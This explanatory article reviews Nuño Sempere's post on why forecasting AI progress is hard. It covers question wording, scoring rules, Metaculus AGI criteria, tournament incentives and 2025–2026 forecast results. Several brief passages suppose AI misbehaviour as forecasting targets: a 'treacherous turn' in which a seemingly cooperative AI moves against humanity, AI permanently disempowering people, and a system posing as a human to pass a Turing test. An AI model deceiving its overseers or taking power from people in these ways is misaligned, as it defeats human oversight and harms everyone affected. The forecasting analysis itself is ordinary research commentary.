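# Nuño Sempere on the hurdles of forecasting AI progress

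## The post and the kind of forecasting it examines

Judgmental forecasting means asking people for the probabilities of specified future events and later scoring their answers against what happened. Statistical forecasting instead uses a model fitted to past data. Researchers, intelligence agencies and charitable funders have applied judgmental forecasting to elections, wars and epidemics. More recently they have applied it to artificial intelligence, asking when machines will reach some level of ability, what computing power will cost, or whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

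On 7 November 2023, Nuño Sempere, a forecaster with one of the better records in the field, published *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, a list of reasons why forecasting may tell us little about AI. He does not reject forecasting, but concludes that none of the ways of thinking about the future of AI is good and that forecasting does about as well as the others.

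### How judgmental forecasting works

This kind of forecasting begins with writing a question whose answer people will agree on afterwards, even if they disagree about everything else. "Will Venezuela's government fall soon?" is too vague because readers will disagree about what "fall" and "soon" mean. Sentinel, a risk-monitoring group that Sempere helps to run, used a better version in a 2025 brief: what is the chance that Nicolás Maduro will still be in power on 1 January 2026? Forecasters call making a question precise in this way operationalization. On public platforms, question writers usually also name the source that will determine the answer and explain how awkward cases will be decided, such as a president who keeps the title but has lost the capital.

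Each forecaster then gives a probability. Most people trained in the method start from a base rate, which is how often similar things have happened before, and adjust it for the specifics of the case. Sempere gives the example of someone thinking of founding a startup. That person can look up how often startups succeed, how often new businesses of any kind succeed, and how friends' startups have done. They can then list the steps needed to succeed and put a probability on each.

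Sentinel's forecasters gave Maduro 30%, 90%, 92%, 95% and 96%. Public tournaments are much larger. In *Large Language Model Prediction Capabilities*, Schoenegger and Park (2023) describe a three-month tournament on Metaculus, an online platform that collects and combines probability forecasts from the public. It drew 843 participants and covered subjects from viral outbreaks to the war in Ukraine. They also entered OpenAI's model GPT-4.

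Next, somebody has to combine the answers. The mean of Sentinel's five probabilities is 81% and the median is 92%, but Sentinel reported 88%. That matches the result of converting each probability to odds (90% becomes 9 to 1), taking the geometric mean of the odds, and converting back. The choice of method matters because it determines how much a single dissenter can shift the group's forecast.

When the date arrives, someone resolves the question by checking the criteria and declaring the answer. Some questions also depend on a condition. The same Sentinel brief gave a 38% chance that another Russian jet would fly over Estonia before the end of 2025 and, if one did, a 13% chance that Estonian or NATO forces would shoot it down. The second number is a conditional forecast, so nobody can score it if no jet comes.

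For questions that do resolve, the usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecaster who gave 70% to an event that then happens scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09; if it fails to happen, the score is 0.49. Answering 50% to everything earns exactly 0.25 every time. On the Maduro question, a "yes" gives the combined 88% a score of about 0.01 and the lone 30% a score of 0.49, while a "no" gives them 0.77 and 0.09. (Some sites add together the squared errors for "yes" and for "no", which doubles every figure.)

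Squaring the error has a useful consequence. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of an event is q but reports p. The score the forecaster should expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster controls only the first term on the right, which is zero when p equals q. Anyone who wants a low score therefore does best by reporting their honest belief. A formula that turns a probability and an outcome into a score is called a scoring rule, and forecasters usually want one with this property.

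Skill cannot remove the second term, q(1 − q), where q is the true chance of the event. This term is 0.25 for a coin flip and about 0.01 for an event that is 99% certain. An average Brier score thus depends heavily on which questions a forecaster answered, so scores from different sets of questions are hard to compare. Rai Sur and Sempere (2025), in *Sentinel*, report an average of 0.1777 for their own group but write that it is unclear what to compare it to, because they do not select questions for difficulty. Tournaments avoid this problem by giving everyone the same questions and ranking people against each other.

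Over many questions, forecasters can use their scores to see where they went wrong, and others can use them to decide whom to trust. The introduction to forecasting on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of the effective altruism movement, describes the whole practice as a feedback loop of this kind. Forecasters get this feedback only as fast as questions resolve.

### Where the method came from

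The modern form of the method owes most to Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who spent years collecting predictions from political experts and checking their accuracy. In 2010 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, started ACE, a programme in which teams of researchers competed to give the most accurate probabilities on geopolitical questions. Tetlock's team was the Good Judgment Project. IARPA ended the contest early and kept only that team for the last two years, according to *Superforecasters smashed all accuracy records in their first-ever competition*, an account by Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project.

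The project called its best volunteers superforecasters. The word has since become a trademark and a credential, but it has a fairly narrow meaning. A superforecaster is a generalist with a top record in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions that resolve within about a year.

Sempere recalls that the purpose of all this was to make US intelligence reports more useful. Officials read those reports because they had decisions to make. Tournaments about AI have kept the format of scored questions, but mostly without readers who have decisions to make.

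### Sempere, Yagudin and their groups

Sempere writes as a practising forecaster. According to the EA Forum's *Samotsvety Forecasting*, he was one of the main founders of the forecasting team Samotsvety, along with Misha Yagudin and Eli Lifland. Yagudin, who runs the research organisation Arb Research, gave early input on the post. The team became known through CSET-Foretell, a forecasting platform later renamed INFER. Samotsvety's *Team achievements* reports that the team placed first there in 2020 and again, by a wide margin, in 2021, with Sempere and Yagudin both near the top of the individual rankings. Sempere had also worked at the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, where he built Metaforecast, a search tool that gathers predictions from many platforms, and he wrote a monthly newsletter about forecasting.

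This background gives the post some authority on how tournaments work, including what they pay, how long people spend on a question, and which questions are miserable to write. Sempere is also partly judging his own work, because the four forecasting efforts he names at the start include Samotsvety's and INFER, where he competed.

Sempere's later career fits the doubts he expressed. He works with Rai Sur at Sentinel, which watches for early signs of global catastrophes. According to Sentinel's newsletter, its software goes through millions of news items a week, language models make a first selection, and a small team of part-time forecasters puts probabilities on what remains. Sur and Sempere describe a rhythm of "days and weeks rather than months and years", and Sentinel tied this timescale to judgmental forecasting itself in an early statement. None of this proves the post right about long-range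 questions.

The post appeared on Sempere's own website. He used to publish a great deal on the EA Forum, but his profile there says that he now posts his research on his own site. In *Forecasting*, a list of his own writing, he links to this post on his blog and to many of the nearby entries on the Forum. There seems to be no copy of the post on the Forum, where a post like this would normally draw a long thread of replies, and so no direct responses there from other forecasters. He mentions the post again in the same list under the foundations of Bayesian reasoning, which treats rational beliefs as probabilities to be updated on evidence, and remarks that these considerations "turn out to be important".

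### What the post claims

Sempere had four attempts to forecast AI in view:

- The Metaculus AI progress tournament. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, traces the forecasts to a 2019 commission from the charitable funder Open Philanthropy and covers 111 questions.
- The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a research body co-founded by Tetlock, ran in 2022. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, describes four months in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts worked through four stages of forecasting on threats to humanity's survival and other catastrophes.
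- Samotsvety's own probabilities for AI progress and its dangers, including the post *Samotsvety's AI risk forecasts*.
- Various questions on INFER about technological progress in the short term.

Sempere's post is an informal list of reasons why forecasting AI progress "can be tricky", with what he calls casual suggestions for improving it. It contains little data. Most of the hurdles are arguments from experience, with examples of questions that go wrong, and a short aside reviews the record of long-term predictions. This makes the post easy to agree with in general but harder to test, although several of the hurdles imply something about how AI forecasts should turn out.

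Near the end of the post, Sempere compares forecasting with other things people around effective altruism have relied on, such as books, think-tank reports and deference to prominent thinkers, and judges that it "does OK". A reader can therefore accept every hurdle he lists and still prefer a Metaculus probability to a pundit's hunch. Sempere also sketches three ways to go on. The first is to trust the long-term forecasts of people who did well on short-term questions, which he calls a Faustian bargain. The second is to write out rival hypotheses about AI and track the evidence for each. The third is to pay for a stronger kind of forecasting than anyone has now.

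Sempere's hurdles raise three disputes, one of which is whether the questions can be settled at all. Phrases like "human-level AI" have many possible meanings, and specifying one takes a lot of work. Questions about some of the outcomes people care about most, such as AI permanently taking power away from humanity, would resolve only when the answer was of no use to anyone. Better forecasters would not help with either problem, because both come from the question and its resolution.

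Sempere also doubts that superforecasters' skill carries over to AI. They earned their title on short-term questions about world politics, whereas AI may change quickly over many years. A commenter on *Samotsvety's AI risk forecasts* had already asked why Samotsvety gave a forecast of 25% where Metaculus had 2 to 2.5%, and whether one group was better, or more biased, or forecasts of such risks were unreliable. Few results could help answer this when Sempere wrote, but more have come in since. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that superforecasters were among those who most underestimated the progress of the previous 18 months.

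The remaining dispute is whether the forecasts are useful, since even an accurate answer to a clear question can be useless. One of the Metaculus questions that Sempere quotes asks what percentage of US GDP software and information services will contribute in the last quarter of 2030. The forecasts can eventually be scored, but it is hard to name anyone who would act differently today on hearing 5% rather than 7%. Sempere thinks most AI forecasting has similarly aimed at a general understanding of the field. He suggests asking instead whether a particular line of safety research will succeed, or whether a safety organisation will get its funding renewed, though he concedes that these might be worse forecasting questions.

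## Whether questions about AI can be stated exactly and settled in time

Sempere argues that many of the most interesting ideas about AI are too imprecise to make good forecasting questions. He cites Misha Yagudin, who knew of at least five operationalizations of "human-level AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine as capable as a person in every area). "Existential risk" is just as imprecise, since it may mean human extinction or the loss of a large part of what humanity could have achieved. Forecasters would have to define human potential before they could forecast the second.

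A question writer can leave such terms vague and accept that forecasters will answer slightly different questions, or can put a lot of work into defining them precisely. Sempere likes neither option, and he considers AI a bit of a bad fit for forecasting because clear definitions for it take so much work to write.

The complaint predates his post. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, observe that most earlier forecasts were about machine intelligence in general, for which nobody had a measure of progress. Their example of a forecast that worked comes from chess, which already had a rating scale that everyone accepted. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs from 1965 onwards and extended the line to predict that a machine would overtake Garry Kasparov in 1997, which it did.

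Part of this work has become easier since 2023. Language models can now write more than a thousand clear questions at a time and resolve nearly all of them correctly months later. Someone still has to decide what "human-level" should mean.

### How far wording moves the answer

AI Impacts, a research group, measured the effect of wording in its survey of 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. It asked some of them when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the median answer was 2047. It asked others when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation, and the median was 2116. Jobs consist of tasks, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks, but it was 69 years later. AI Impacts assigned the two versions at random, so differences between the respondents cannot explain a gap that large.

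A defender of tournaments can answer that these survey respondents were giving quick opinions, whereas tournament forecasters have detailed criteria in front of them. This is fair if the forecasters read the criteria and base their forecasts on them, but outsiders can't easily check whether they do.

Public predictions still vary a lot in how much they define. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will AGI 2027 predictions be graded?"; Lee, 2026) compares several. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* ends its nine predictions for the coming year with "AGI 2027" and doesn't define it. The report also grades its own ten predictions from the previous year, counting two hits, five partial hits and three misses. Its rule that a prediction with several conditions must meet all of them doesn't help in grading "AGI 2027", which has no stated conditions.

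FRI's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has surveyed experts, superforecasters and the public since 2025, defines AGI as AI that outperforms experts in the top 10% on 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a human. The median forecast for its arrival is 2050.

### FLOPs per dollar, automation and "leading labs"

Some of Sempere's best examples are phrases that already look exact, such as "FLOPs per dollar", the number of arithmetic operations that a dollar of computing buys. If a dollar buys 10¹⁸ operations, a developer willing to spend $1 billion can afford a training run of 10²⁷ operations, so a forecast of the ratio seems to be almost enough to predict the size of future models.

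Dollar amounts are hard to use in exact questions about AI. Sempere describes Inflection, an AI startup, raising $1 billion from Nvidia and Microsoft and paying the same companies $1 billion for chips and data centres. When the money returns to the investors like this, the stated price is a poor guide to what the computing cost.

What counts as an operation is also unclear. Chips can do more operations per second on 8-bit numbers than on more precise 64-bit ones, and engineers disagree about whether a multiplication followed by an addition, a standard step in AI training, counts as one operation or two. If halving the precision doubled a chip's speed, someone could quadruple the reported FLOPs per dollar on the same hardware by switching from 16-bit to 8-bit figures and counting that step twice instead of once.

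*AI safety forecasting questions* (2023), a companion list that Open Philanthropy commissioned, settles this by counting any addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers as one FLOP, whatever their precision. One question on the list, about the operations per second per dollar of Nvidia's most advanced chip, also avoids the circular deals. The definition is clear, but a rising trend may partly reflect a move to lower-precision arithmetic.

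Automation is harder to define because businesses often replace a service with a different one. A restaurant owner may redesign the menu around what machines can do, and a portable music player offers a different experience from a concert. The companion list uses all human work hours in 2023, and what they were meant to produce, as its baseline. It measures automation by how many fewer hours people will need, in some later year, to get the same kind of output "or a close substitute". Under this rule, ordering screens at McDonald's count as automating the waiter, even though a waiter may be more attentive.

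Someone still has to decide how close a substitute must be. The starting year also matters, since by one estimate on the list, machines have already automated more than 99% of labour because most people no longer farm. According to the list, settling such a question might take a small research project.

A "leading lab" is defined as one that, within the last two years, has carried out a training run within two orders of magnitude (a factor of 100) of the largest ever at the time of the run. If the record is 10²⁶ operations, a lab that does a run of 10²⁴ counts as leading for two years, even if the record reaches 10²⁷ in the meantime. The definition includes newcomers and Chinese labs that a fixed list might miss. It is also generous, as Sempere says, and it can be applied only while somebody knows the size of the largest run.

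### The data needed to settle questions

Sempere therefore asks for systematic data on AI, like that of the website Our World in Data, with regular series including the price of computing, model sizes, benchmark scores, company valuations and safety funding. He also wants to connect the data to forecasting. A guaranteed survey of researchers would replace the surveys now held every few years, and forecasting tournaments would include questions about its results five years ahead.

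Some of this now exists. Lee reports that LEAP had reached its eighth survey by spring 2026. Metaculus has a question on the best score before 2027 on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning benchmark with public results. Forecasters can follow such scores as they come in, though Todd found that most people expected slower progress than they got.

Data on computing power are less reliable. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) is a question about whether a training run will reach 10²⁷ operations before June 2027. According to its background notes, developers often keep the true figures private. The notes rely on estimates by the research group Epoch AI, so forecasters are partly predicting what Epoch will estimate.

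Official sources can also disappear. The Metaculus question *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024) concerned a training run of at least 10²⁶ operations before 2026. Its 32 forecasters gave it a 90% probability. Metaculus annulled the question on 20 January 2025, presumably because Donald Trump returned to office that day and revoked the executive order that had required developers to report runs above that size.

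### Metaculus's two AGI questions

The dates people quote most often for AGI come from two Metaculus questions, one on a "weakly general" system and one on a general system. *When will the first general AI system be devised*, on the forecasting site Manifold, copies the second question with its full criteria. A single system has to meet every condition in its column.

| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
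|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner silver prize | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, against judges trying to unmask it |
| Knowledge | Reach the 75th percentile in SAT mathematics, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data | Score 75% on every subject of a broad exam-style benchmark and 90% on average |
| Reasoning | Score 90% on Winograd schemas, which test what a pronoun refers to | Solve 90% of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
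| Action | Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions |
| Community forecast | September 2027 | November 2030 |

Both questions were still open in the second half of 2026. At that time, Metaculus showed these forecasts with ranges of September 2026 to November 2029 and March 2028 to October 2036. Earlier that year, its forecast for the weaker milestone was June 2028.

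These criteria are about as exact as anyone has managed, but they can still give the wrong result. Most of the tasks are short, so a system might pass them all and be unable to carry out a month-long project, while another might do every office job and fail the model car task. In the Turing test, a judge can identify most chatbots by asking how to make a chemical weapon and getting a polite refusal, so a developer would have to build a system willing to pose as a person. The SAT condition is hard to check because developers seldom disclose what they train on.

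The general question can be resolved by a demonstration, a "confident credible statement" from the developers, or a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts he chooses. *AI safety forecasting questions* also uses judges, as its main remedy for vagueness. Many of its questions resolve to the best estimate of a "resolution council", a group that agrees to research the matter and give a subjective verdict. This seems to work well where informed people would mostly agree once they saw the evidence. But forecasters must then also predict the judges' verdict, and the judges may disagree as much as everyone else about whether AI is "human-level".

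Another reply is to define a milestone by what a company would choose to do. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI that can do an AI lab's programming in place of people. The definition becomes more precise if one asks whether the lab would rather dismiss all its human programmers or stop using AI for programming. To answer, the lab would have to weigh every awkward part of the job, including those that no benchmark covers. But it will probably never face the choice, so outsiders would have to guess or rely on what the lab says.

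### Bundles of overlapping questions

The remedy Sempere discusses at greatest length comes from *Future Indices*, a report by CSET, a Georgetown University think tank. An organiser asks several imperfect, overlapping questions, such as questions about different versions of AGI, and combines the answers into an index, so that the flaws of any one question matter less. Sempere calls the report great, but he notes that asking more questions costs more, that near-identical questions can be dull to forecast, and that "disempowering humanity" stays ambiguous however many questions are asked about it.

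Metaculus has since tried something close to this. *Announcing Indexes* (Hickman, 2025) describes a scale from −100 to 100 for questions such as how ready the world will be for AGI in 2030. Whoever creates an index picks its component questions, gives each a weight and decides whether a "yes" raises or lowers the total. For the first index, workshop participants proposed questions they would ask an oracle about the world just before AGI, then each divided ten points among them. Eight questions remained, and those tied for first place concerned a public list of AI safety incidents and laws on outside audits, transparency and companies' compliance with their own safety policies. By mid-2026 Metaculus listed three indexes, two of them about AI.

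Choosing the weights takes much of the judgement that writing a definition would have taken, and Hickman allows that they can be "vibes-based". Averaging also loses information. Suppose an index has two equally weighted questions, one on audits and one on incident reports. The index will be zero if both are 50% likely, and also if one is 90% likely and the other 10%. If the two are independent, the chance of getting both is 25% in the first case and 9% in the second, so someone who thinks readiness requires both should much prefer the first.

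The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and colleagues apply a similar idea to AI systems. According to *Which events will happen before AGI is released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?*, their AGI score combines ten equally weighted mental abilities, and GPT-4 gets 27%. A system missing half of one ability could still score 95%.

### Outcomes that settle too late

Some questions resolve too late, however exactly they are worded. Sempere's example is whether AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than 5% or 95% of people. Questions about good outcomes have a related problem if forecasters earn money for being right. They have an incentive to answer "no" to a question such as "will we get unimaginable wealth?", because the winnings from "yes" would arrive when money matters least.

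An illustration with made-up numbers shows how strong the effect can be. A forecaster thinks a world of vast wealth is 50% likely, and expects a dollar there to be worth a tenth of a dollar in the ordinary world. They can pay x dollars now for a bet that returns one dollar if the wealthy world arrives. If it does, they gain 1 − x dollars, each worth a tenth as much. Otherwise they lose x. They break even when

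0.5 × 0.1 × (1 − x) = 0.5 × x

so x = 0.1/1.1, or about 9 cents. Anyone who read that price as a probability would take a person who believes 50% for one who believes 9%.

Brier scores do not cure this if the prizes for a good score lose value in the same way. With a belief of q, and money worth m times as much in the wealthy world, the report p that minimises the expected penalty is

p = qm / (qm + 1 − q)

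which again gives 9% for these numbers. For human extinction m is zero, so the best report is zero whatever the forecaster believes. Metaculus shows 1%, from 168 forecasters, on whether humans will be extinct five years after AGI. They may well mean it, since people also forecast out of curiosity and pride. The score gives them no reason to.

A loan can avoid part of the problem. The sceptic pays the believer now, and the believer repays a dollar later only if the ordinary world continues. Someone who gives the wealthy world a 50% chance will accept 50 cents, ignoring interest, provided they can spend it before the change comes. That price reveals the belief, but the sceptic has to trust the believer to have the dollar when it is due.

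Some disputes about AI never lead to bets. Sempere points to the debates held in late 2021 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of AI catastrophe. These did not lead to a string of $100,000 bets. He argues that some views about AI are unfalsifiable until a "treacherous turn", when a seemingly cooperative AI moves against humanity, and that they imply too little about the next few years for their holders to bet on. He is not sure forecasting can do much about this problem beyond pointing it out.

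### Forecasts that change what they predict

A published forecast of disaster may lead people to prevent it. Suppose a risk is 40% if nobody publishes a forecast, and publishing a forecast of p leads governments to reduce the risk to 0.4 − 0.5p. The only forecast that stays correct after publication is about 27%, the solution to p = 0.4 − 0.5p. That forecast would be accurate, but it would not show that the risk would be 40% without action.

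Sometimes no published forecast can be correct, because the outcome depends on the forecast. Suppose governments act only on forecasts above 10%, and acting cuts a risk from 20% to 1%. Publishing a forecast of 20% then lowers the true risk to 1%, while publishing 1% leaves it at 20%.

The obvious fix is a conditional forecast, which gives the probability if nobody takes any measures, but nobody can score it once somebody does. For example, fifteen Metaculus forecasters estimated that AGI would arrive in May 2030 if three AI labs constrained their models' capabilities before 2026, and in April 2028 if they did not. The labs did not constrain them, so Metaculus annulled the first question, and no one will ever be able to check the two-year difference, which is what a policymaker would care about.

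The difference might not measure the effect of restraint anyway. Alexander (2026) explains in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that a conditional forecast can mix up the effect of an action with the effects of the circumstances that produce it. For instance, labs might hold back because progress had already slowed, and AGI would then come later even if restraint had no effect. Forecasters can separate such background factors by giving a probability for each combination of them, but ten yes-or-no factors make 1,024 combinations. Alexander thinks AI forecasters could manage that many, and they need no refunds when a condition fails.

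FRI is testing how good they are at this with *Freeciv*, a strategy game that researchers can replay from a saved position with one thing changed. This is a clever way to see what would have happened otherwise, though AI policy, unlike a game's rules, can change.

### Forecasts of forecasts, and proxy questions

A chained forecast asks about a group's future opinion of an event rather than the event itself. For example, an organiser might ask what probability a respected group will give, a year from now, to AI causing a catastrophe this century. That question resolves in a year and pays out while money still has its usual value. Sempere objects that chaining adds indirection and extra work. It also rewards people for predicting an opinion, so if the group stays overconfident, forecasters can score well by copying its mistake. The method works best when the group will have learned something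 important before the question resolves.

Proxy questions replace the distant outcome with an event that will happen or fail to happen soon. They restore the feedback that forecasting depends on and let people with opposing views find out who was closer. But the proxy may be only loosely connected to the outcome people care about. *AI safety forecasting questions* includes a question on the first sale of 10,000 fully self-driving cars, on the reasoning that if engineers cannot build those by some year, they probably cannot build a world-destroying agent either. That inference may not hold, because an AI could do its damage through computers without being able to drive.

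Another weakness of benchmarks, according to the list, is that test questions may have got into GPT-4's training data, in which case a high score would show less than it seemed to. Sempere says only that proxies bring their own problems, but Goodhart's law also applies here. A measure becomes less reliable once people start aiming for it, and AI developers openly aim for high benchmark scores.

The best reply is to choose proxies by how much they would change a forecaster's mind. Hickman credits FRI's work on "conditional trees" with a way to measure this. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%, and would move to 12% or 8% depending on how an evenly balanced proxy question came out. An accurate forecast on that question would be of little use for judging the risk of catastrophe. A forecast on a question that would move them to 19% or 1% would be much more useful, though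 such a question may be hard to find.

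## Whether good forecasters are good at forecasting AI

Superforecasters have a good record on short-term questions, but Sempere calls them an imperfect fit for long-term ones.

### Why short-term skill may not carry over

In ten years, a forecaster can predict, check and adjust forty times on three-month questions but only once on ten-year questions. Sempere mentions an app for "past-casting", or forecasting events that have already happened, but considers such shortcuts imperfect. They are especially awkward for AI, because anyone who follows the field already knows how the last ten years went.

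Practice on short questions may also teach bad habits. The heuristic "Things will change more slowly than you think" works well for next month, when most governments will still be in power and most wars will still be going on, but it may mislead over ten years. Forecasters often can't tell where an intuition came from, so they may not notice when they apply it where it doesn't fit. Sempere adds that they learned to forecast in a period of comparative technological stagnation, and may have adapted to it as startups adapted to low interest rates.

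He illustrates the problem with a world that has a 2% chance of a pandemic or other large catastrophe, which would mean one every 50 years on average. Suppose one forecaster correctly says 2% every year and another says 0%. Their Brier penalties add up as follows:

| | Says 2% | Says 0% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years without a catastrophe | 20 × 0.02² = 0.008 | 0 |
| 50 years with one catastrophe | 49 × 0.02² + 0.98² = 0.98 | 1.00 |

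The chance of 20 quiet years in a row is about 67%, so the forecaster who is wrong will probably have the better record after two decades. Sempere writes that the people who said 2% will have the poorer record by the time a catastrophe comes. With Brier scores, this is true until the catastrophe happens, which puts them ahead by only 0.02. That is less than the difference between saying 60% and 70% about a single event that happens. With a logarithmic score, the forecaster who said 0% would do far worse after the catastrophe, because the penalty for saying 0% to something that happens is infinite. But until then, that forecaster would still have the better score.

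A long record of correctly predicting little change is therefore weak evidence that someone can judge the chance of a large one.

Forecasts about AI also depend on who is on the panel. Sempere's group Samotsvety and the panel FRI picked for its existential risk tournament both had good short-term forecasters, but Samotsvety expected more from AI. Hadshar reports that in a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070 and a 3.8% chance of AI that makes the world economy grow by more than 15% in a year. Nobody had tested superforecasters over such a long period. Anyone quoting "the superforecasters" on AI can therefore choose between quite different answers, and short-term records do little to show which is better.

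### Time, pay and reasons not to share

Sempere also thinks that forecasters put too little work into each question. By convention, they do fairly little research and then give a number. He blames this partly on money, as most platforms pay nothing and even the well-funded ones pay badly, which keeps forecasting a hobby. Metaculus also had a scoring rule that encouraged people to forecast on many questions, so ten quick guesses could score higher than one long investigation. A quick look at the polls may be enough to forecast an election, but there is no similar shortcut for forecasting whether a new way of training AI will keep working.

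Turnover makes this worse. As hobbyists advance in their careers, the hours they spend forecasting cost them more in lost income, and many stop. Projects also end when the person behind them moves on, and Sempere's examples include the Metaculus AI progress tournament. Someone who makes a ten-year forecast may leave long before they can learn anything from it.

A tournament that pays by rank can discourage forecasters from sharing information, even if its scoring rule rewards honest forecasts. Suppose a forecaster finds a document that raises their probability from 50% to 90%. Posting it in the comments doesn't hurt their own Brier score, but it lets every rival move to 90% too, so the forecaster loses their advantage.

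Prizes for the top few places can also tempt people to exaggerate, as Sempere and Alex Lawsen argued in a 2021 paper on forecasting platforms. In a contest with one question, where everybody thinks the event is 70% likely, a forecaster who says 100% has a worse expected Brier score than those who say 70% (0.30 instead of 0.21), but will beat all of them 70% of the time. Long tournaments weaken this effect but don't remove it.

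Metaculus has since replaced its old points with scores that include a "peer score", which compares each forecaster with others on the same question. That should make rankings a better guide to skill, but sharing a discovery still puts the person who made it at a disadvantage. Sempere suggests putting forecasters into teams, so that members gain by sharing what they know, or using scoring rules that need more capital but reward collaboration.

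### The long-range record

When Sempere wrote, superforecasters had hardly any record on long-term questions, because the programme that produced them only began in 2010. He quotes Tetlock's 2015 book *Superforecasting*, in which Tetlock wrote that he, like the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the essayist Nassim Taleb, saw no evidence that anyone could predict politics or economics ten years ahead, beyond the obvious and occasional lucky guesses. In Tetlock's earlier research, experts' accuracy declined toward chance by five years out.

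As a counterpoint, Sempere cites a 2023 paper, *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, in which experts forecasting 25 years ahead had a Brier score of 0.07, which he says "isn't terrible". That score is hard to judge without knowing how often the events happened. If 7.6% of them did, someone who answered 7.6% to every question would also score 0.07. The paper also concerns things that change slowly, whereas the worry about AI is that it may change fast.

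Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy, read research by Arb and others on past futurists as showing that their record was "fine". Sempere regards that reading as spin. He gives more space to the blogger Dan Luu, who found that futurists who applied a few big ideas to everything did badly, while the more accurate ones knew their subject deeply and tended to learn from earlier mistakes. If Luu is right, an hour of research by a generalist is a poor way to forecast AI.

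### What Metaculus had shown by 2023

In 2023 Metaculus analysed all 152 of its resolved AI questions, 64 of them yes-or-no and 88 with answers on a continuous scale. According to Open Philanthropy's (2023) review of the AI progress tournament, Metaculus's forecasts were significantly better than chance on both kinds, but worse than its average across all subjects.

Prieto, who wrote the review, looked at the 69 tournament questions that had resolved by that June. The forecasts had an average logarithmic score of 0.70. Higher scores are better, and a forecast that treats every value in the range as equally likely scores zero. The average for all such questions on Metaculus was 2.17.

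About 70% of the tournament forecasts scored above zero, and even a perfect forecaster would not reach 100%. For example, if one person forecasts the total of two dice using the exact odds and another gives every total from 2 to 12 the same chance, the first will score better on only two throws out of three. Comparing these forecasts with the rest of Metaculus is a little unfair, because many of the AI questions closed more than a year before they resolved, which is unusual there.

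Some of Prieto's results count against Sempere's doubts. Forecasts made about two years ahead were no less accurate than those made less than a year ahead, though most AGI forecasts cover much longer periods. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks, but they overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Across all the questions, Prieto found no bias toward expecting too much or too little change.

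In late 2019 and early 2020, Metaculus had run a smaller set of AI questions with a mix of its top forecasters and AI safety experts. This group averaged 1.77 on the 11 continuous questions, much better than the tournament's 0.70. That is only weak evidence that adding experts helps, because the questions were few and may have been easier.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Generalists have done worse on AI since then. Superforecasters in FRI's 2022 tournament gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It*, a book about the danger of AI, points out that AI did so in July 2025. One miss is weak evidence, since events correctly given a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 times.

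LEAP provides more evidence. Its experts include AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers and economists. FRI surveys the panel every month and repeats some questions to see who has changed their mind. Ezra Karger, an economist at the Chicago Federal Reserve, helps lead LEAP, according to Gizmodo.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results of the eighth survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. One question was about the "time horizon" that METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, uses to measure progress. This is the length of the software tasks that an AI can complete 80% of the time, measured by how many hours they take a human expert. It stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened. For the end of the year, the median superforecaster expected 3.5 hours, the median expert 3.4 and the public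 3. The superforecasters' figure implies a doubling about every seven months. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

Todd compared LEAP forecasts with what had happened by October 2026. He was on the panel and generally expected faster progress than its other members, so the table lists his forecasts separately.

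| Measure | Panel's forecast for end of 2026 | Todd's own forecast for end of 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Mostly lower than Todd's | 32% | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | On average well below Todd's | 23% | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | About 3 hours for most | 6 hours | 3 hours reached in April 2026 |
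| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $225 billion (all frontier AI revenue) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Most panellists also expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7%. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. Expecting little change therefore worked well for forecasting GDP and jobs, but poorly for forecasting what AI can do and how much its makers earn.

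Todd finds that AI experts forecast better than superforecasters and the public, though they also expected slower progress than occurred. But knowing the subject did not always help. In December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed over 1,000 AI researchers. Their median date for AI solving an open mathematical problem of Millennium Prize difficulty was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to a Millennium Prize problem, the Navier–Stokes problem on fluid flow. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

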